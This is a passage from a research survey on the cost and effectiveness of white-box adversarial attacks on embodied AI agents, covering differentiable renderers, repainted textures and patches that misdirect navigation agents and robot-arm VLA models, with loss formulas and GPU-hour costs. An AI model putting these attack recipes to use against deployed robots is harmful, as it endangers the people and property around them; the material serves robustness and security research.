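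Differentiating through a renderer can still exhaust the memory of recent hardware. In *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) used Mitsuba 3 on a 16 GB RTX 5080 to render a picture carried through a glass pipe, at only 320 by 320 pixels and 64 samples per pixel. Standard differentiation used 11.38 GB when light could travel through up to 16 steps, and ran out of memory at 32. Their companion paper, *Stochastic Graph Compression for Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026), reports that standard differentiation also ran out of memory beyond 32 samples per pixel. Both tests traced light from the lamp, which needs more storage than tracing it from the camera because one path from a lamp can contribute to several pixels.

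A mesh rasteriser stores much less for a texture attack. With a fixed shape and matt surfaces, it stores only which texels each pixel mixes, their proportions and the lighting. Soft edges take more memory. PyTorch3D records the nearest K triangles at every pixel (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020, *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*). With K = 50, it stores up to 50 records per pixel, while a sharp-edged image needs one. An attacker who changes only colours can set K to 1.

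### Recomputing instead of storing

The simplest way to save memory is to process the images one at a time. If the attacker treats the robot's path as fixed, the program can compute the gradient for one image, add it to a running total and discard the intermediate results. Peak memory then doesn't grow with the number of images in an update, although the GPU may work less efficiently than with several images at once.

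This does not work when the gradient includes the robot's motion, because the backward pass has to run through the whole episode. The usual remedy is checkpointing, in which the program saves its state at intervals, discards everything in between and recomputes each stretch when the backward pass reaches it. For an episode of 400 equal steps, saving 20 checkpoints and recomputing 20 steps at a time means storing about 40 steps' worth of data instead of 400. Recomputing adds roughly one forward pass, which increases the total time by about a third if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

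*FluidLab* (2023), a simulator for robots that handle liquids, uses checkpointing for tasks of tens of thousands of steps. When the GPU's memory fills, the program moves the latest state to ordinary memory or to disk, clears the GPU and continues. It later reloads the saved states in reverse order and simulates each stretch again. Vicini and colleagues say checkpointing suits ray tracers less well because even a single checkpoint of a renderer's state tends to be large and slow to retrieve.

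Radiative backpropagation, a method from 2020, avoids the stored record by treating the gradient as light. The camera "emits" the loss gradient of each pixel into the scene, where it bounces from surface to surface. Each surface with adjustable paint collects the gradient that reaches it. But the gradient for a patch of paint also depends on how much ordinary light falls there, so the program has to trace new rays at every bounce to estimate that light. A path with n bounces then takes about n²/2 steps instead of n.

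Skipping these extra rays makes the method fast but biased. In tests by Vicini and colleagues, the biased version produced gradients of the wrong size for the colour of a matt floor and of the wrong sign for surface roughness and fine relief. The error in size may matter little to an attacker who uses only the gradient's sign, but an error in sign would push the attack in the wrong direction. The theory behind radiative backpropagation also assumes that the scene's geometry does not change, which Worchel and Finnendahl (2025) identified as another source of bias.

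Path replay backpropagation avoids both the stored record and the extra rays. The renderer chooses its rays with a random number generator, and restarting the generator from the same seed produces the same rays. The program first traces each path and keeps only the seed and the final brightness. It then traces the path again and computes the gradient at each bounce.

Suppose a ray leaves the camera, bounces off a mug that reflects 0.5 of the light and a wall that reflects 0.4, and reaches a lamp of brightness 10. The path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 to the pixel. Its sensitivity to the mug's reflectance is 2 / 0.5 = 4, and its sensitivity to the wall's is 2 / 0.4 = 5. The program can compute each sensitivity from just the stored total and the reflectance at the current bounce, so it can discard the data for one bounce before moving to the next. When light also enters the path at intermediate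 bounces, the program subtracts each contribution from the total as it passes that bounce.

On three test scenes with adjustable surface properties, Vicini and colleagues found that standard differentiation used 21.4 to 21.6 GB of memory, while path replay used at most 0.3 GB. Unbiased radiative backpropagation used as little memory as path replay but took 128 seconds on a living room scene, more than four times as long as any other method they timed on that scene.

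Beresna and Fiume extended replay to light traced from lamps. Because one path can then reach several pixels, their main method traces every path three times. It used 0.55 GB of memory at every path length in the glass-pipe test. Computing the gradient for the roughness of the pipe's wall took 0.016 seconds with paths of up to 4 steps and 0.164 seconds with paths of up to 128. Standard differentiation was faster only for the shortest paths, so saving memory did not usually make the computation slower.

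Tilting the wall changes the direction of the light, and gradients for the tilt took up to 1.68 seconds to compute, about ten times as long as gradients for roughness. An attacker who repaints a matt mug avoids this extra work, because new paint changes how much light the mug reflects without redirecting it.

### How fast are the renderers?

*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020), which introduced nvdiffrast, gives the most systematic timings for meshes. It compares three renderers on single objects of different complexity, using an NVIDIA TITAN V with 12 GB of memory. One of them, Soft Rasterizer, is an earlier program that blurs the edges of triangles. The times below are in milliseconds and cover one forward and one backward pass for one image.

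| Renderer | 5,344 triangles, 256 × 256 pixels | 308,170 triangles, 256 × 256 pixels | 5,344 triangles, 4096 × 4096 pixels | 308,170 triangles, 4096 × 4096 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| nvdiffrast | 2.0 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| PyTorch3D | 26.9 | 115.9 | 508.9 | 5,567 |
| Soft Rasterizer | 10.9 | 788.9 | 1,082 | 72,277 |

The differences come mainly from how each program finds the visible triangles. Soft Rasterizer compares every triangle with every pixel. PyTorch3D first rules out triangles by region of the image, but still spends time on surfaces hidden behind others. Nvdiffrast uses the GPU's graphics hardware, which discards hidden surfaces early. Discarding them early should matter more in a house, where walls hide most of the mesh, than for a mug on a table. The benchmark does not test this directly, because Soft Rasterizer could not draw scenes from the inside.

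The comparison somewhat favours nvdiffrast because its developers ran the test, and did so without texture lookup, which a texture attack needs. The gap at high resolution is too large for texture lookup alone to explain, but at the small image sizes many policies use, an attacker should expect a time of more than two milliseconds.

Few of these benchmarks report memory. Ravi and colleagues measured PyTorch3D on point clouds instead of meshes, using an NVIDIA V100. Eight clouds of 200,000 points each, drawn at 256 by 256 pixels with up to 50 points per pixel, took about 75 milliseconds and just over 1 GB. Large images can take far more memory. *GTR-Mesh* (2026), which reconstructs meshes from photographs, had to divide the image into tiles when it ran nvdiffrast at double resolution. It estimated that a full frame would take 45 GiB and 580 milliseconds.

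For Gaussian splatting, the backward pass is often slower than the forward pass. *PennyGS* (Nge, Shi and colleagues, 2026) profiled an existing splatting program on an RTX 3070, using a garden scene of one million coloured blobs. At 1600 by 1037 pixels, the backward pass took 5.4 times as long as the forward pass. With 10.5 times as many pixels, the forward pass took 6.3 times as long as before, and the backward pass 4.8 times as long. Tripling the number of blobs roughly doubled both times.

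The backward pass is slower than its arithmetic alone would explain. *From Splats to Silicon* (2026), a survey of efficient splatting, attributes the delay to many pixels contributing gradients to the same blob. The GPU has to add these gradients one after another at a single place in memory, so some of its processors wait. A texel that appears in many pixels can cause the same delay.

Banthia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *FastGRT* that much of this time can be saved. They started with a program that traces rays through the blobs. On an RTX PRO 6000, with a full-resolution outdoor scene of a bicycle, its backward pass took 484 milliseconds of a 659-millisecond training step, about 4.6 times as long as the forward pass. They combined the gradients of neighbouring pixels before writing them to memory, and stored the list of blobs that each ray had hit, which the original program recomputed.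 With both changes, the backward pass took 43 milliseconds, less than half the time of the forward pass. In tests of the same scene at a lower resolution, peak memory rose from 32.6 GiB to 49.0 GiB. Despite the extra memory, storing more was a better choice here than recomputing, unlike in Mitsuba.

Nge and colleagues cut the training time for ordinary splatting to 6 minutes 25 seconds for 30,000 steps on an RTX 3060, or about 13 milliseconds per step, with less than 2 GB of memory. Each step used a quarter of the pixels in a full-resolution photograph. These programs adjust the position, shape and opacity of every blob as well as its colour, and their images are much larger than a policy needs. A 224 by 224 image has about one thirty-third as many pixels as the smaller garden image. An attacker who changes only the colours of one object should therefore need less time per image than these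 programs do in training.

### The renderer's share and the policy's share

Renderer benchmarks leave out the policy, which may have billions of parameters. Measurements that separate the renderer's share of an attack's computing time from the policy's are hard to find, so the shares can be estimated only roughly. The survey by Hull and colleagues compares attacks by goal, method and victim model, but not by computing time.

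If a policy with 7 billion parameters, the size of OpenVLA, splits the image and instruction into 300 tokens, the units that a language model processes, a forward pass takes about 4.2 trillion operations, or two per parameter for each token. The backward pass to the image takes about the same number, and would take twice as many if the attacker also needed gradients for the weights, as in training. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, the forward pass and the backward pass to the image together take about 84 milliseconds.

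With this policy, a 2-millisecond pass through nvdiffrast would take up about 2 per cent of the time per image. PyTorch3D, which took 27 to 116 milliseconds on small images, would take up between 24 and 58 per cent, and a ray tracer that needs 5 seconds per image would take up 98 per cent. The mesh timings come from an older GPU than the one assumed for the policy, so the renderer's share would probably be lower if both ran on the same modern hardware. The share would be lower still with policies that refine an action over several steps, because the gradient has to pass through each step.

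The policy's weights also take up 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, which is more than the TITAN V in the mesh benchmark has. Storing the intermediate results for the backward pass takes additional memory, which grows with the number of images the GPU processes at once.

By this estimate, the policy probably takes most of the time for Chen and colleagues, who render one object with nvdiffrast and attack large VLAs. The renderer probably takes a larger share for Yang and colleagues, who use PyTorch3D to render the mesh of a house. Navigation agents are also often much smaller than VLAs. By the same arithmetic, a policy with 100 million parameters would need only about 1.2 milliseconds, so even nvdiffrast would take more than half the total time.

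Research on training robots gives some indirect support. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (You, Liu and Abraham, 2025) trained policies from camera images using a simulator with differentiable physics. It rendered the images normally but left the renderer out of the gradient, which reduced both computation and memory. A simulated humanoid learned to run in four hours on one RTX 4080, and the method outperformed one that differentiated through the renderer. The omitted part of the gradient was the effect of the robot's own movement on its view, which most texture attacks also omit. A texture attack still needs the gradient from the image to the texture, so it can't leave the renderer out entirely.

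The split between policy time and renderer time determines which savings are worthwhile. If the policy takes 98 per cent of the time, a faster renderer hardly helps, and the attacker saves more time by using fewer frames or fewer EOT samples. A texture attack with a fast rasteriser may then take little longer than a flat-patch attack that uses the same number of images. If a ray tracer takes most of the time, the attacker saves more by using fewer rays, a smaller image or a simpler model of light, but the gradients may then be for a scene that looks less like the real one.

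## What have white-box attacks on navigating agents achieved, and at what cost?

The first embodied agents that researchers attacked through a differentiable renderer were simulated robots moving around houses. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) describes itself as the first study of this kind, and *UniTexture* (2026) traces current texture attacks on robot arms back to it. In 2024, Yang and colleagues steered an agent through scans of real buildings by repainting the furniture, and reported how long each attack took to compute.

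### Wrong answers in simulated houses

The 2020 study attacked agents that perform embodied question answering, in which an agent explores a simulated house to answer a question such as what colour the car is. The agent moves until it decides to stop, then answers from the views it has collected. The main target was an agent called PACMAN, which started 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object it was asked about.

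The simulator drew its images with OpenGL, a standard graphics system that supplies no gradients, so the researchers replaced OpenGL with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. For each past view, their attack measured how strongly the image features affected the probability of the correct answer. It kept the three most influential views and repainted all the objects in them, usually no more than six. Each attack ran for up to 60 updates and averaged over five camera positions around each object. No pixel of the rendered image could change by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels.

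*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* reports that PACMAN's accuracy fell from 50.23 to 6.17 per cent on 10-step tasks and from 39.94 to 3.42 per cent on 50-step tasks. MeshAdv, an older method that alters 3D objects without considering the agent's history, cut accuracy on 10-step tasks to 16.07 per cent, so much of the damage did not depend on choosing the right views.

The number of repainted objects mattered most for questions about where an object is or what is on it. PACMAN answered 28.51 per cent of these correctly when the attack changed a single object, but only 4.67 per cent when the attack spread the same amount of change over several objects. An attacker in a real room would therefore have to repaint much of what the robot sees, or accept a weaker effect.

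The accuracy figures measure the agent's answers, not its movements. To disrupt its movements, the researchers optimised other textures to make the agent stop early. On 50-step tasks, the attacked agent made almost no progress towards its target and ended 46 per cent farther from it than usual. On 10-step tasks, where the agent starts close to the target, its final distance hardly changed.

The study's "black-box" results come from transfer. The researchers first tried the textures made for PACMAN on three other agents, whose accuracy on 10-step tasks fell from 48–50 per cent to 6–8 per cent. All three closely resembled PACMAN, but one had a different type of memory, one had no memory and one had a different image encoder.

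The researchers then put the repainted scenes back into the original OpenGL renderer, where the attack still worked, but less well. They suggest that saving the textures as compressed JPEG files removed some of the pattern, and that small differences between the renderers weakened the attack further. A real camera probably differs from the neural renderer more than OpenGL does, so a physical attack could lose more of its effect.

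Altered textures fooled the agent more than they fooled people. On 30-step tasks, PACMAN's accuracy was 4.26 per cent with altered textures and 27.14 per cent with altered shapes. In an online survey with 600 responses, people recognised 83.3 per cent of the objects with altered textures but 32.7 per cent of those with altered shapes.

The study also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of the attack. The researchers retrained PACMAN on equal numbers of ordinary and repainted scenes, then computed new white-box attacks against the retrained agent. On 110 questions in five houses, it answered 23.56 per cent correctly under attack, compared with 5.67 per cent for the original agent. Training with random noise raised accuracy only to 8.49 per cent. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because every ordinary scene in a training batch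 needs a newly computed attack.

In the same tests, strong random noise alone on the objects lowered the original PACMAN agent's accuracy to 22.14 per cent. Some of the drop in accuracy under attack may therefore reflect a general weakness to unfamiliar surfaces.

### Steering an agent to a chosen place

Yang and colleagues attacked vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows a written instruction, such as to walk past the sofa and stop at the stairs. They tested the attack on HAMT, a widely used agent that combines the instruction, the current view and a record of earlier views. HAMT moves between fixed points in a scanned building and receives a panorama of 36 pictures at each point.

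For each attack, the researchers chose a route past a large piece of furniture, a plant or a television. The object had to fill at least 40 per cent of one of the 36 pictures. They optimised its texture on other recorded routes through the same point, then tested it on the chosen route. The attacker's destination was at least three metres from where the instruction led.

The test used instructions that neither the attack nor HAMT had seen, in buildings where HAMT had been trained. The attacker made each texture for the building where it was tested. The test moved the agent along the correct route to the object, then let it choose its own way. The results therefore apply to agents that have already reached the object, and do not measure how often a robot would pass it.

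The instructions came from two collections. Those in Room-to-Room (R2R) average 29 words and about five moves, while those in Room-across-Room (RxR) average 78 words and about eight moves. In the table below, an agent reaches a destination if it stops within three metres of it. For the first row, the attacker optimised separate textures solely to make the agent stop.

| Outcome on new instructions, per cent | R2R, no attack | R2R, attack | RxR, no attack | RxR, attack |
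|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops at the object | 0.98 | 75.98 | 14.17 | 25.20 |
| Reaches the attacker's destination | 3.66 | 21.61 | 5.51 | 20.47 |
| Passes the attacker's destination at some point | 11.36 | 38.46 | 35.43 | 78.74 |
| Reaches its own destination | 82.42 | 53.85 | 59.06 | 25.59 |

Stopping an R2R agent was much easier than steering it. A texture can stop the agent by changing one decision while the object fills much of the view, but steering requires it to influence several decisions in a row, some after the object has left the view. In the R2R steering test, 59 of 273 agents reached the attacker's destination, compared with 10 without an attack. At least 24 per cent of the attacked agents reached neither that destination nor the one they were instructed to reach, so the textures also caused many failures the attacker had not planned.

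Forcing agents to stop was far less effective on RxR. Yang and colleagues attribute this to RxR's longer routes, from which HAMT had learned not to stop early. The steering results support their explanation, since nearly four in five attacked agents passed the attacker's destination but only about one in five stopped there.

Yet the RxR agents' success at their own tasks fell by 33 percentage points, compared with 29 for the R2R agents, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the robot would have done slightly better on RxR. The RxR test also covered only 20 objects in nine buildings, compared with 68 objects in 39 buildings for R2R, so a few unusual objects could have affected the RxR result more.

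The agent's path matched the attacker's more closely when the object used in the attack covered more of the view, and large objects such as sofas and tables worked particularly well. Whether the instruction mentioned the object made no significant difference.

### The computing cost of one texture

An R2R attack took 40 minutes on average on one NVIDIA A40 GPU, and an RxR attack took 90 minutes. With 300 updates for R2R and 600 for RxR, each update took about 8 or 9 seconds:

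R2R: 40 × 60 / 300 = 8 seconds per update

RxR: 90 × 60 / 600 = 9 seconds per update

The full sets of steering attacks then took

R2R: 273 × 40 / 60 = 182 GPU-hours

RxR: 254 × 90 / 60 = 381 GPU-hours

Each update used 16 episodes with three rendered viewpoints each, or 48 panoramas. An R2R attack therefore processed 14,400 panoramas at about 0.17 seconds each, including the passes through HAMT. But all 16 episodes in a batch continue along the same attack route, so they share the same three viewpoints. A program could render these once per update and reuse them for every episode. Yang and colleagues do not say whether their program did this. If it did not, the change would remove most of the rendering without altering the attack.

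They describe the computation as substantial, and it did limit their experiment to a sample of the possible RxR attacks. But an attacker who needs only one texture would spend little. If a GPU-hour costs one dollar, an R2R texture costs about 67 cents and an RxR texture $1.50.

Most textures fail to steer the agent, so each success takes more GPU time than a single attempt. The R2R attacks led 49 more agents to the attacker's destination than would have gone there anyway, or one for every 3.7 GPU-hours. The RxR attacks led 38 more there, or one for every 10 GPU-hours. An attacker with several suitable objects could lower the risk of failure by optimising a texture for each, testing them all in simulation and using the best. Optimising ten R2R textures would take less than seven hours on one GPU.

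The main R2R figures also somewhat understate what the method can do, because more computation would have improved the results. In a smaller R2R test with 147 attacks, 300 updates brought 19.05 per cent of agents to the attacker's destination and 600 brought 26.53 per cent, but 900 gave no further gain. If the time grows in proportion to the number of updates, 600 updates take about 80 minutes.

### What the savings cost

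The attack took only 40 minutes because Yang and colleagues had simplified the rendering. They limited the viewpoints and pictures, reduced the number of triangles in the building's mesh, and lowered the resolution of its textures.

The attack was almost useless with only one rendered viewpoint. In that setting, 4.08 per cent of agents reached the attacker's destination, compared with 3.66 per cent in the main test without any attack. Adding a second and a third viewpoint improved the attack, which suggests that a fourth might help too, but the researchers did not test one.

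Rendering only the pictures that show the sofa probably doesn't weaken the attack, because in PyTorch3D the other pictures contribute no gradient to the sofa's texture.

The effect of using a coarser building is harder to assess. Without an attack, HAMT's success rate was about six percentage points lower on rendered images, on both RxR and R2R. Part of this loss comes from the scans, which reproduce thin and reflective objects badly, and part from the coarser meshes and textures. The loss does not inflate the attack results, because the comparison without an attack also used rendered images. But the attack was optimised and tested with the same renderer, and the OpenGL test from 2020 suggests that testing with a different one would weaken it.

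### What an attacker needs besides a GPU

The 40 minutes do not include the time needed to obtain the attack's inputs. Yang and colleagues already had HAMT's published weights, existing research scans of the buildings, the exact points where the agent would stand, and recorded routes and instructions for each attack.

An attacker with the model's weights and a scan of the building could run this attack on one rented GPU, but extra GPUs can't substitute for the weights. The attacker needs the weights once for each robot model, a scan once for each building, and GPU time once for each object.

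Instructions are probably the easiest part to obtain, because an attacker can write them, but their number matters. In the smaller R2R test, success rose from 12.93 per cent with one instruction per recorded route to 19.05 per cent with three.

The fixed standing points matter more for a real robot. HAMT always sees a given sofa from the same few places, but a wheeled robot could stop anywhere between them. If an attacker needed ten camera positions around each of the three points, and the time grew in proportion, the R2R attack would take nearly seven hours. That is still feasible, but one texture would have to work from many more angles and might succeed less often.

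### Would a black-box version cost more?

Yang and colleagues expected a black-box version to be "plausible at an increased computational expense" but did not build one. In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since attacked the same agent on R2R without gradients and in less time.

AdvNav adds smooth noise, which resembles haze or dust on a lens, to every image that the agent receives. In each round, it runs the agent with ten candidate patterns, scores them by how far the agent strays from its goal and how close it comes to choosing wrong moves, and combines the best ones for the next round. An attack on HAMT took 6.77 rounds on average, at about 32 seconds per round, or 3.6 minutes in total. This is about one-eleventh of the time for an R2R texture, although the two attacks ran on different GPUs. The attack used only about 2.4 GB of GPU memory.

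It also caused more failures than the R2R textures. HAMT failed on 49.70 per cent of the instructions it normally completed, whereas those textures reduced its success by about 35 per cent in relative terms.

These results do not settle the question, because AdvNav solves an easier problem. It changes the whole camera image, which requires access to the robot's software or lens, and any failure by the robot counts as a successful attack. Li, Jiang and colleagues also searched for a new pattern for each instruction and tested it on that instruction, whereas a repainted sofa has to work on instructions the attacker has never seen. Their attacker also receives the probability of each possible move and a measure of how well the agent navigated, which a deployed robot might not provide.

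The comparison shows that a black-box attack is not always slower than a white-box one. AdvNav is fast partly because a few numbers describe each noise pattern, so the search space is small. A sofa's texture can have many thousands of colour values, and only a few of the possible patterns are likely to send an agent to one particular place. Yang and colleagues' prediction is plausible for that task, but neither study tested it.

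### Later attacks and newer agents

The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) found that research on attacks against navigation agents was still fairly limited. Later studies have mostly tried to make agents fail rather than control where they end up, so the HAMT results remain the best evidence on steering an agent with a texture.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* reports testing white-box patches on six kinds of object. The attack optimised the patches with Mitsuba 3, using 20 viewpoints and 100 updates. On average, the patches cut the agent's success rate from 94.85 to 72.46 per cent. Object textures made with the method from 2020 cut it only to 84.44 per cent.

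A moving agent can find an object even when its detector misses it in most views. With a texture made by the 2020 method, the detector missed a television monitor in 85.12 per cent of views, but the agent still found the monitor in every test episode. An agent sees an object many times as it searches, and one correct detection may be enough. The new patch raised the share of missed views to 98.35 per cent, and the agent's success rate fell to 60 per cent.

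These navigation figures are rough. The study mentions 100 test episodes for each kind of object, but success rates such as 93.75 and 81.25 per cent cannot come from exactly 100 episodes, so the actual number of episodes may be much smaller. In the navigation tests, though, the patches did have to work in a different renderer from the one used to optimise them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, attacked two newer agents, SPOC and FLaRe, by changing only the lighting. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths through simulated houses, and FLaRe is SPOC trained further by trial and error. The attacker controls a single lamp and sees where the agent goes. The attack first searches for a harmful brightness, then switches the lamp on or off whenever doing so would turn the agent farther from its goal.

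Across three kinds of task, the gradient-based attack caused 52.73 to 100 per cent of normally successful episodes to fail. Repainting the walls by trial and error, without gradients, caused 37.57 to 87.50 per cent to fail, and random brightness alone caused 12.20 to 75.00 per cent. An attacker who only wants these agents to fail may therefore not need their weights.

The lighting attack still requires many trial runs. In a preliminary test of SPOC over 200 episodes, success rates at the best and worst fixed brightness levels differed by less than ten percentage points. The much higher failure rates came from finding a harmful brightness for each episode separately, which requires running the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. An attacker in someone's home could rarely do that.

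Li, Tang and colleagues criticise white-box textures because such strange patterns rarely appear in homes. This is a good reason not to use the textures to estimate how often a robot will fail by accident, but a weaker objection to using them as a security test, since an attacker would put the pattern there on purpose.

Agents built on large general-purpose models do not seem safer. Li, Jiang and colleagues also attacked MapGPT, which uses such a model to choose each move. Their noise made 65.96 per cent of normally successful episodes fail when MapGPT used Qwen3-VL, and 87.30 per cent when it used GPT-4V. Random noise with only its average and spread tuned caused 58.76 per cent to fail with Qwen3-VL and 76.92 per cent with GPT-4V. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because language models can respond differently to the same input and the attack runs each task many times.

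*Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (2025) attacks navigating agents with 3D objects optimised over many views, giving more weight to the important views. *PINA* (2026) inserts misleading text into the agent's input without changing the scene.

*NavTrust* (2026) found that seven recent agents also performed substantially worse with realistic damage to colour images, depth measurements and instructions. The researchers tried four ways of making agents more robust, and saw an improvement when they ran two agents on a real mobile robot. These tests used ordinary faults, so they do not show whether the same measures would stop a texture optimised against the agent.

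## What have white-box attacks on robot arms achieved, and at what cost?

In simulation, white-box attacks have made robot arms fail in most trials, and sometimes in all of them. An arm has less room for error than a wheeled robot searching a house, because its gripper has to close on an object that may be only a few centimetres wide. The main test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies the things to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long strings several steps together. The model attacked most often is OpenVLA, which fails about a quarter of these tasks even without an attack.

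### Flat patches pasted into recordings

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA with a flat patch and no 3D renderer. They pasted the patch into camera images from recordings of ordinary robot tasks, ran the policy on the patched images, and computed the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels. Pasting only copies colours to known positions, so it adds almost no computation. To prepare the patch for different angles, they slanted and rotated it at random before each update.

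OpenVLA outputs seven numbers for each movement: three changes of position, three rotations and the state of the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks a bin as a classifier picks a label. A standard attack on a classifier only lowers the probability of the correct bin. The policy may then choose a neighbouring bin, which changes the number by about 0.007 and hardly affects the arm's movement. Wang and colleagues therefore designed three losses that depend on the movement itself.

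The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes a number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. Its loss for one number is

L = ( Σ p_b · b − a_far )²

where p_b is the probability of bin b, with the bins labelled from 0 to 1, and a_far is the far end of the range. Suppose the correct value is 0.2, so the far end is 1, and the policy gives a probability of 0.7 to the bin at 0.2 and 0.3 to the bin at 0.3. The weighted average is 0.23 and the loss is 0.77², or 0.593. Moving 0.01 of probability from the bin at 0.2 to one at 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.011. Moving it to the bin at 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.0015, so the gradient favours large errors.

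The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three position numbers as one movement in space:

L = α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖

Here a is the correct movement, a′ the movement under attack, cos the cosine of the angle between them, and ‖a′ − a‖ the distance between their end points. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2. Halving a movement one unit long without turning it gives a loss of 0.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. Turning the full-length movement by 90 degrees gives 0.14, and reversing it gives −0.7. The attacker minimizes the loss, so the patch tends to send the arm the wrong way instead of slowing it down.

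The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) raises the probability of a bin the attacker chose. For example, choosing the bin for zero stops the arm from moving along one axis.

A patch covering 5 per cent of the image raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5 per cent to between 99.8 and 100 per cent when optimised with UADA, and to 89.7 per cent with UPA. A random-noise patch raised it only to 28.3 per cent. The standard classification loss did almost as well as UADA, at 99.5 to 99.8 per cent, so an attacker who only wants to cause failures in LIBERO does not need the new losses.

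UADA caused larger errors than the standard loss. When the attack targeted one position number, the average error was 21.0 per cent of the largest possible with UADA and 14.1 per cent with the standard loss. UADA was also more effective when the patch was built on images different from those it was tested on. Wang and colleagues built some patches on photographs of real robots and tested them in LIBERO. In the Object suite, the UADA patches caused at least 98.8 per cent of trials to fail, compared with about 60 per cent for patches made with the standard loss.

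Freezing a movement with TMA made a task fail only if the task needed that movement. Stopping the arm along any of the three position axes caused more than 99 per cent of trials to fail. Stopping its rotation about one axis caused 67.6 per cent to fail, because many of the tasks do not require that rotation. The supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) also reports how close the actions came to other targets, which is better evidence that the attacker controls the arm than a high failure rate. The actions differed from a target of −0.5 by 0.049 on average, and from a target of 1.0 by 0.132.

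The near-100% failure rates come from tests that favoured the attack. The patch sat at the same pixels in every frame, in a place chosen to cover nothing important, and was never slanted or rotated. A printed sheet on a real table would look distorted from most angles, and the arm could hide part of it. The patches also had a much weaker effect on LLaRA, a VLA with a different design. The UADA patches built on real photographs raised its failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty.

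Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA, which was trained on a narrow range of robots and camera positions, relies on the arm's appearance, and that the patch acts as a false arm. Later, *Hidden in Plain Sight* presented patches that look more natural, and Lu and colleagues made patches that transfer better to other models.

### Repainting the object in the gripper's path

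Chen and colleagues compared flat patches with textures on the objects the arm handles. When they changed the camera angle in simulation, the failure rate caused by the patch fell from 100 to 67.4 per cent, and when they rotated the objects it fell to 63.4 per cent. With their textures, the failure rate stayed between 80.8 and 88.1 per cent under the same kinds of change.

Their method, Tex3D, works around MuJoCo's lack of gradients by joining MuJoCo's picture of the scene to nvdiffrast's picture of the repainted object. (Other attackers replace the simulator or estimate the gradient.) With a mask M that is 1 at the object's visible pixels and 0 elsewhere, the joined picture is

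I = M × I_object + (1 − M) × I_scene

The gradient passes back through the first term to the object's colours.

The rendered image has to match the image from the policy's camera, or the attacker will optimise the texture for images that the policy never receives. A renderer uses the object's position, the camera's position and direction, and the properties of the lens to calculate where each point on the object appears. Even a one-degree difference in direction between the two cameras shifts an object by almost five pixels in a 224-pixel image with a 45-degree field of view. When Chen and colleagues left out the camera alignment, the failure rate of OpenVLA under attack fell from 88.1 to 65.8 per cent.

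Leaving out the model of the light cut it to 76.8 per cent. *UniTexture*, which uses the same two-renderer approach, describes one way to match the light. The attacker renders the object in its original colours, compares the result with the simulator's picture, and adjusts the lamps and the material to minimise the difference. These settings stay fixed while the attack changes the texture.

Chen and colleagues also checked that the joined pictures did not cause failures by themselves. With the original colours, OpenVLA failed at most 1.2 percentage points more often on joined pictures than on MuJoCo's own.

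Optimising vertex colours instead of texels made the attack stronger, even though it allows fewer patterns. The failure rate rose from 82.9 to 88.1 per cent on OpenVLA and from 58.3 to 69.3 per cent on π0.5, a newer VLA. This supports the researchers' view that fine detail tends to exploit quirks of a single viewpoint or model.

Weighting critical frames also helped the attack, but only because the larger weights fell on the right frames. In the example where the grasp had a weight of 0.90, reaching for the object had 0.37, carrying it 0.32 and putting it down 0.20, so an error during the grasp counted four and a half times as much as the same error during the release. When Chen and colleagues assigned the weights at random, 73.7 per cent of trials failed, fewer than with equal weights.

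### How much of the failure comes from the attack?

Chen and colleagues tested four VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that makes far fewer mistakes, and π0 and π0.5 output a sequence of continuous movements instead of choosing bins. The table gives the average task failure rate, in per cent, across the four LIBERO suites.

| Texture on the object | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
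|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 24.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 31.1 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Optimised on a single frame | 69.0 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Tex3D, to cause any failure | 88.1 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Tex3D, to force a chosen wrong movement | 90.5 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

Random noise and plain colours had little effect. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 27 to 30 per cent when the object was painted green, red, yellow or blue. Most of the rise in failures under Tex3D therefore comes from the optimised pattern rather than the object's unfamiliar look.

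A texture optimised on a single frame made OpenVLA fail in more than two thirds of trials. The rest of the method raised the failure rate by a further 19 percentage points for OpenVLA and 24 for π0.5. The newer models fail much less often in normal use but are only moderately harder to attack.

The attack works even with subtle colour changes. Chen and colleagues limited the changes to 16, 32 or 64 out of 255 brightness levels, and also tested the 64-level limit with a penalty for visible differences from the original. All four settings raised the failure rate substantially, and the larger limits raised it more. Chen and colleagues describe the changes under the 16-level limit as nearly imperceptible.

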